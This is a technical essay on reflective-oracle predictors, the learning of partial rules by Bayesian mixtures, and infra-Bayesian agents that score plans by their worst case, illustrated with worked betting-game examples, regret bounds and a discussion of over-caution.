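No program can replace a reflective oracle. If a program could compute the oracle's answer probabilities, it could also compute ξ's forecasts and print the less likely bit each time without relying on random answers. The resulting sequence would be computable, so it would have a source in the class, and the diagonal argument would apply again.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in 2016, however, that the oracle can be limit-computable. A program can then produce successive approximations that converge to ξ's forecasts, but it cannot determine when they are accurate. Forecasts from M and normalised M are also limit-computable and meet no stronger standard of computability, so the reflective predictor is no more idealised than Solomonoff's in this respect, though none of the three is a practical method.

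Like M, ξ depends on the choice of universal machine, but it also depends on an arbitrary choice of oracle. Wyeth and colleagues note that when a program never prints anything, an oracle can complete it in any way. Every distribution, however complex, is therefore in the class for some reflective oracle, but no single oracle can cover them all, because there are only countably many programs. A particular uncomputable sequence of free bits may be predictable with one oracle and not with another. The guarantees for the patterned bits hold with any of these oracles, although the constant C may change.

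### Can a Bayesian mixture learn a partial rule?

The reflective predictor is a counterexample to Kosoy's general claim on AXRP that Bayesian updating fails even on the even bits if no hypothesis captures the odd bits. Its class contains only complete models, and none of them generates most sequences of free bits, yet it learns every computable rule whatever the free bits are. Like any single distribution, ξ gives a definite forecast for every free bit. These forecasts don't prevent it from learning the rule, because the hybrid makes the same ones and loses no weight relative to ξ when they are wrong.

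The argument also works for a literal Bayesian mixture. ξ itself only dominates such a mixture, since the oracle has filled in some missing probability. If the programs get weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, in the order in which they appear in a list, the weights add up to 1 and the mixture is itself in the class. The hybrid that copies the mixture is also in the class, and the loss on the patterned bits is at most log₂(1/w), where w is the hybrid's weight. This limit may be much larger than with weights based on K, but it is still finite.

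This supports Garrabrant's earlier view that a mixture's success with such rules depends on the hypotheses it contains, not on Bayes' rule. It also means that adding a hypothesis can spoil the result. cousin_it's earlier construction works against ξ too. If each odd bit is the value to which ξ gives the lower probability, ξ still learns the even bits on its own, but an equal mixture of ξ and a hypothesis that encodes only the odd bits does not learn the even bits.

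The added hypothesis must come from outside the reflective class. If it were inside, its rule-following copy would be there too and would give the whole sequence probability 1, while ξ gives the first n pairs at most 2^−n. The new mixture fails because no hypothesis in it copies the new mixture's own forecasts. Restoring the guarantee would require choosing an oracle whose class includes the added hypothesis and constructing a new predictor from that oracle. Kosoy's theorem applies to any countable family of incomplete models, so it doesn't require changing the family in this way.

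## Choosing actions when only some bits are predictable

A predictor can learn the patterned bits and still give definite forecasts for the free ones. An agent that bets on the forecasts may lose as much on the free bits as it wins on the patterned ones. In infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy and Alexander Appel's theory of such agents, the agent uses incomplete models to decide which bets are worth making.

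### Scoring a plan by its worst case

Kosoy gave the rule in its simplest form in the 2021 interview on AXRP. Each hypothesis is a convex set of distributions with a prior weight, and a plan specifies what the agent will do after every possible history. To score a plan, the agent finds the plan's lowest expected reward within each set, then averages these values using the prior weights. It chooses the plan with the highest score before the first bit arrives. If every set contains only one distribution, this is the ordinary Bayesian rule of maximising expected reward.

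In a simple betting game, the agent can bet on each bit or abstain. A correct bet earns 1 unit, a wrong one loses 1, and abstaining earns nothing. Suppose the agent's only hypothesis is the set of all distributions in which every even bit is 0. If it bets on 0 at the even positions and abstains at the odd ones, it earns 1 unit per pair of bits, whatever the odd bits are. Betting at an odd position as well would lower its worst-case earnings, because whichever value it bets on, the set includes distributions in which that bit has the other value.

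Now suppose the agent gives equal weight to two sets, "even bits all 0" and "even bits all 1". The first even bit shows which set is right, so only the first bet is in doubt. The table gives the totals over n pairs if the agent bets correctly on every later even bit.

| Action at the first even bit | Total if even bits are 0 | Total if even bits are 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on 0 | n | n − 2 | n − 1 |
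| Bet on 1 | n − 2 | n | n − 1 |
| Abstain | n − 1 | n − 1 | n − 1 |

All three plans have the same score. At worst, the agent gets 2 units less than the n units it could have guaranteed if it had known the right set from the start.

A Bayesian who knows that the even bits are 0, but thinks each odd bit is 1 with probability 0.6, would bet on the odd bits too. Each bet on an odd bit has an expected gain of 0.2 units, so the Bayesian expects to gain 1.2 units per pair of bits. If an adversary makes every odd bit 0, the Bayesian wins 1 unit on each even bit and loses 1 unit on each odd bit, for a total of 0 per pair.

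Learning from the free bits doesn't necessarily help. Suppose that after h ones in m free bits, the Bayesian's forecast of a 1 is (h + 1.2)/(m + 2), which also starts at 0.6. If the adversary always picks the bit the Bayesian bet against, the forecasts run 0.6, 0.4, 0.55, 0.44, 0.53 and so on. They approach 1/2 but never equal it, so the Bayesian keeps betting and loses every time.

### Regret and learnability

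Let V(C) be the highest worst-case reward of any plan under a set C. A plan's regret with respect to C is V(C) minus the plan's worst-case reward under C. In the example with two sets, V is n for both. Betting on 0 first therefore has a regret of 0 for one set and 2 for the other, while abstaining first has a regret of 1 for each.

The plan with the highest score also has the lowest average regret, because the average of V(C) doesn't depend on the plan. Regret is never negative, so the regret for a set with prior weight w is at most 1/w times the average regret. Here the average regret is 1 unit and each weight is 1/2, so the limit is 2 units.

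The limit grows slowly with the number of rules. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate rules, each of which predicts every even bit from the bits before it. The agent can use the halving algorithm from the section on error rates, betting with the majority of the rules that have not yet failed. It makes at most nine wrong bets, each leaving it 2 units worse off than a correct bet would, so its regret is at most 18 units, whichever rule is true and whatever the free bits are.

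A family of sets is learnable if suitable plans can make the regret per round tend to zero for every set in the family as the number of rounds grows. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an informal exposition, uses an equivalent idea in which the agent discounts future losses less and less. If a countable family is learnable and every set has positive weight, the plans with the best scores learn it. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) uses a stricter definition, in which the regret over T rounds must grow no faster than T^p for some p below 1.

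Some families of hypotheses cannot be learned because they contain traps, meaning actions with irreversible consequences. For example, pressing a red button first might bring the best reward forever and pressing a blue one first the worst under one hypothesis, with the buttons reversed under another. No plan has low regret under both. Ordinary Bayesian agents have the same difficulty. The betting game has no traps, because the agent can still bet correctly later, whatever its earlier results.

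*Performance guarantees* also shows that learning is always possible in a bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly chooses from a fixed list of actions, each with its own set of possible outcome distributions. The agent can usually choose the action with the best average reward so far, while trying the others less and less often. An adversary can make a poor action look good for a while, but only by giving the agent good rewards. Once the rewards get worse, the action's average falls and the agent switches.

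### How fast an agent can learn

When outcomes are random, a single observation may not refute a false hypothesis, so regret is usually higher than in the betting game. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) analyses this case as a game in which the agent chooses an action and an adversary picks the outcome's distribution from a set that depends on the action and that the agent doesn't know. For a class of hypotheses defined by linear constraints, regret after T rounds is proportional to √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. Without the constant, that is 100 units after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round. No algorithm can do better than √T in general, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and already require it.

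Appel and Kosoy improved the constant and extended the theory to many other decision problems. Their method for finite families resembles the market of Clara and Otto, with one bettor for each hypothesis and prices that keep the bettors' total wealth constant. They also had to add a bettor who profits when the forecasts are too optimistic. For example, suppose an action's average reward is 0.8, and the true hypothesis is that it is at least 0.7. A forecast of 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis but could lead the agent to choose the wrong action.

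Their forecasts have an explicit error bound, unlike those in Kosoy's 2017 theorem. With 1,000 hypotheses, the expected squared Hellinger distances between the forecasts and the true set sum to at most ln 200,000, or about 12.2, with 99% probability. (Hellinger distance is a standard measure of the difference between distributions.) This is close to the bound for Bayesian updating when the truth is among the hypotheses.

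Appel and Kosoy didn't make the resulting agents computationally efficient, but Kosoy and Pathak did so in 2026 for a special case. In this case, actions are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another, rewards are linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations for the average outcome. Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid of average outcomes it has learned are possible. It chooses the action with the best worst-case reward over this ellipsoid, repeats that action for a while, and enlarges the ellipsoid if the average outcome falls outside. The algorithm never needs to learn about outcomes that the adversary doesn't use.

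The first version of the algorithm repeated each action for a fixed number of rounds, and its regret grew like T^(2/3). OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra improved this to √T by having the algorithm stop repeating an action as soon as the evidence against it was strong enough. Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, meaning that an efficient algorithm for it could also be used to efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. For example, if the set of outcomes is a simplex (a generalised triangle) instead of a ball, even an agent that already knows the true hypothesis cannot find the best action efficiently unless P = NP.

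### Keeping to a plan after new evidence

The agent chooses its whole plan in advance because it might reject that plan if it recalculated later. Kosoy explained on AXRP in 2021 that the obvious way to update a set, conditioning every distribution in it on the new bit, has this problem, which is called dynamic inconsistency. The original plan may hedge between possible futures, but once one of them occurs, the updated agent ignores the others and sees no reason to keep the hedge.

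For example, suppose that the first bit is a fair coin flip and the second is either certain to be 1 or certain to be 0, with no known probability for either. The agent already holds a bet of 1 unit that the second bit will be 1, but this bet counts only if the first bit is 0. If the first bit is 1, the agent can make a new bet or abstain. Its expected rewards, calculated before the first bit, are:

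| Plan if the first bit is 1 | Second bit certain to be 1 | Second bit certain to be 0 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet on 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Abstain | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The agent's best plan is to bet on 0, which balances the bet it already holds. Suppose the first bit is 1 and the agent updates both distributions separately. The old bet no longer matters, so betting on 0 has a worst case of −1 and abstaining has a worst case of 0. The agent therefore abstains. If it always does this, its worst-case expected reward at the start is −0.5, which it could have avoided by keeping to the plan.

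Kosoy and Appel solve this by attaching two numbers to each distribution. One is the prior probability of what has happened, and the other is a constant equal to the expected reward from what could have happened but didn't. After a first bit of 1, the probability is 1/2 whether the second bit is certain to be 1 or certain to be 0. The constant is 0.5 in the first case and −0.5 in the second. Betting on 0 is worth 1/2 × (−1) + 0.5 = 0 in the first case and 1/2 × 1 − 0.5 = 0 in the second. Abstaining is worth 0.5 or −0.5, so the updated agent prefers the bet, as it did at the start.

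Kosoy's example was counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment about a perfect predictor that flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $1 million, only if the agent would have paid on heads. Agreeing in advance to pay is worth $499,950 on average, but an agent that sees heads and ignores the tails outcome refuses to pay. In the 2022 interview on AXRP, Kosoy acknowledged that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already described an equivalent update rule in terms of preferences between plans.

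### Why not average over the set?

In the 2022 interview, Filan asked what an agent would lose by averaging over the convex set. Kosoy answered that it would lose a guarantee, because a plan scored by its worst case does at least that well in every environment in the set.

This argument is stronger for actions than for forecasts. The reflective predictor learns every computable rule without using sets, but an agent that uses its forecasts to bet on the free bits isn't guaranteed to keep what it wins on the patterned ones. A designer could choose an average that gives each free bit a probability of 1/2, which would make the agent indifferent between betting and abstaining in the original game. But if a correct bet earned 1.1 units instead of 1, the agent would bet on every free bit given the same forecast, with an expected gain of 0.05 units per bet. An adversary who could predict these bets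 would make them all lose.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses the same payoffs in a story about two agents, Bob and Ingrid. There are two yes-or-no questions, and each answer is equally likely. A skilled predictor named Omega decides which question to ask. Bob, a Bayesian, considers either bet favourable, but the chance that both his answers are right is 1/4. The rest of the time, Omega can ask a question he will get wrong. Bob's expected result is therefore 1/4 × 1.1 − 3/4 × 1 = −0.475 units per round. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, allows for every way Omega might choose the question, so she declines to bet.

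The example shows that Bob's model of Omega is wrong. A Bayesian who expected Omega to pick the harder question would decline the bet, as Ingrid does. Ingrid's advantage is that she doesn't need to know how Omega chooses.

### Is worst-case scoring too cautious?

Free bits may turn out to be easy to predict, and an agent that always prepares for the worst could miss this. In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) studied choices between treatments when even unlimited data would not fully determine which is better. They found that in a general class of these problems, an agent can maximise worst-case welfare while ignoring all the data.

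*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, and one of the paper's tests shows the same behaviour. One action gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other gives the same reward with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change every round. The agent always chooses the second action, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It doesn't switch even if the first action keeps giving more reward, because an adversary could lower that action's probability after the switch.

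In both examples the uncertainty lies within a single set, so the agent has no narrower hypothesis to learn. A prior over several sets can give it one. In the betting game, suppose the set "even bits all 0" has a weight of 0.999, and a narrower hypothesis, in which every odd bit is also 1, has a weight of 0.001. The agent could bet on 1 at the odd positions until it loses one of these bets, and then abstain. Under the broader set, it loses one unit in the worst case. Under the narrower hypothesis, it gains an extra unit per pair. Over n pairs, the expected advantage over always abstaining is 0.001n − 0.999, so an agent that expects to play more than 999 pairs will test the narrower hypothesis even though it considers it very unlikely.

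Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret for every set also exploits environments that are not hostile. Its average reward approaches or exceeds the highest reward that any true hypothesis guarantees. If every odd bit is 1, the narrower hypothesis guarantees 2 units per pair, so the agent must eventually earn about that much.

This only works if one of the hypotheses captures the regularity. Without such a hypothesis, agents can sometimes still exploit the regularity by using methods for adversarial bandits. Kosoy and Pathak note that one of these methods, Exp3, has low regret whenever there are finitely many actions. This means it earns nearly as much as the fixed action that would have done best in hindsight, and that action earns at least its guaranteed payoff on average. At the odd positions, the actions are to bet on 0, bet on 1 or abstain. If 90% of the free bits are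 1, Exp3 earns nearly 0.8 units per free bit. If the bits are chosen by an adversary who cannot foresee Exp3's random choices, its expected loss over n pairs grows only like √n.

Competing with the best choice in hindsight can be much harder when actions affect later states. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of such problems in which regret must grow exponentially with episode length. Measuring regret against the worst-case guarantee avoids this, which is an important reason to accept the weaker standard.

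Caution can also lower an agent's reward. In another of Aryal and colleagues' tests, one action earns 1 unit with probability 0.7 and the other earns 1 unit with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the first action also occasionally loses 1,000 units. The Bayesian agent starts with a probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent assigns no such probability and prepares for both kinds of world. The table shows the median regret, measured against the best policy for the actual world.

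| Share of worlds that are risky | Bayesian's prior for a risky world | Bayesian's regret | Infra-Bayesian's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

In the mostly safe worlds, choosing the worse action loses 0.4 units per round, so a regret of 39.6 equals doing so 99 times. The Bayesian does much better there because its prior is right. If the infra-Bayesian agent had treated "safe" and "risky" as separate hypotheses with those same prior weights, it would have behaved like the Bayesian. How cautious the agent is therefore depends on which uncertainties the designer puts inside a set and which they give prior weights.

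### Unexplained good luck

*Performance guarantees* raises a less obvious problem with the example of an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. The agent expects everything it doesn't understand to go as badly as possible. If it then has enough good luck that none of its hypotheses explain, it can burn its hand and still do better than its guarantee, so low regret no longer gives it a reason to avoid the stove.

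A variant of the betting game has the same problem. Suppose the agent can bet only on the even bits, all of which are 0, and receives a bonus of 3 units for every free 1. One plan always bets on 0. Another bets on 0 after a free 0 and on 1 after a free 1, so it always loses the bet that follows a bonus.

| Free bit | Reward for always betting correctly | Reward for losing after each bonus |
|---|---|---|
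| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 |

Both plans guarantee 1 unit per pair, so worst-case scoring under this set doesn't distinguish between them. Adding the hypothesis that every free bit is 1 would break the tie, because 4 units per pair can be guaranteed under that hypothesis and the second plan earns only 2.

A hypothesis can help even if it predicts most, but not all, of the 0s that reduce an agent's loss. *Performance guarantees* gives the example of a sequence with a 1 at each position that is not divisible by a square such as 4, 9 or 25, and a 0 at every other position. About 60.8% of the bits are then 1. Suppose that the agent loses 10 units on each 1 whatever it does, and loses 1 more unit for each careless action. If its only hypothesis allows any sequence, its worst case is a loss of 10 units per bit, so it can always be careless, losing 7.08 per bit, and still have low regret. Adding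 the partial rule that every position divisible by 4 or 9 holds a 0 lowers the worst case to 6.67 units per bit, so an agent with low regret cannot always be careless. It could still be careless about 59% of the time, and a more detailed rule would lower that limit.

A more general solution would be a hypothesis that limits the average loss from everything the agent doesn't understand, but it is hard to choose the period for the average. If the hypothesis requires some good bits in every hundred, or in any other fixed period, longer and longer runs of bad bits will refute it. If the period is a fraction of the agent's lifetime, the agent may have to accept large losses to test the hypothesis. For example, it might have to spend half its life touching a stove to find out whether the stove will later turn things to gold. *Performance guarantees* leaves the problem unsolved.

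### Exploitation and the equivalent Bayesian

An agent that can abstain from every bet and scores plans by their worst case will not choose a plan that is certain to lose money, because abstaining scores higher. But it can miss a certain gain if it considers offers separately. Suppose one person offers a bet that earns 1.1 units if the next free bit is 1 and loses 1 unit otherwise, and another offers the same terms for a 0. Either bet alone has a worst case of −1, but together they earn 0.1 units whatever the bit is. An agent that knows about both offers will accept both. If it learns of the second offer only after refusing the first, it will refuse the second too.

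For any one problem, a Bayesian with a suitable prior could follow the same plan. Kosoy noted in 2021 that a prior over sets of distributions is equivalent to a single larger set, whose members are weighted averages of one distribution from each original set. If the agent can also randomise in a way that the environment cannot predict, then by the minimax theorem its best worst-case plan is also optimal for a Bayesian who believes in the least favourable distribution in that larger set. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would choose the same action as their agent in the test with two ranges of probabilities.

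In the original betting game, the least favourable distribution makes the free bits fair coin flips. A Bayesian with this belief is indifferent between betting on them and abstaining, so the belief alone does not prevent the losses that worst-case scoring rules out. The least favourable distribution also changes with the rewards. In the game with a bonus for each free 1, it makes every free bit 0. A Bayesian with this belief is certain that it will never receive a bonus, so its plans for what to do after receiving one do not affect its expected reward.
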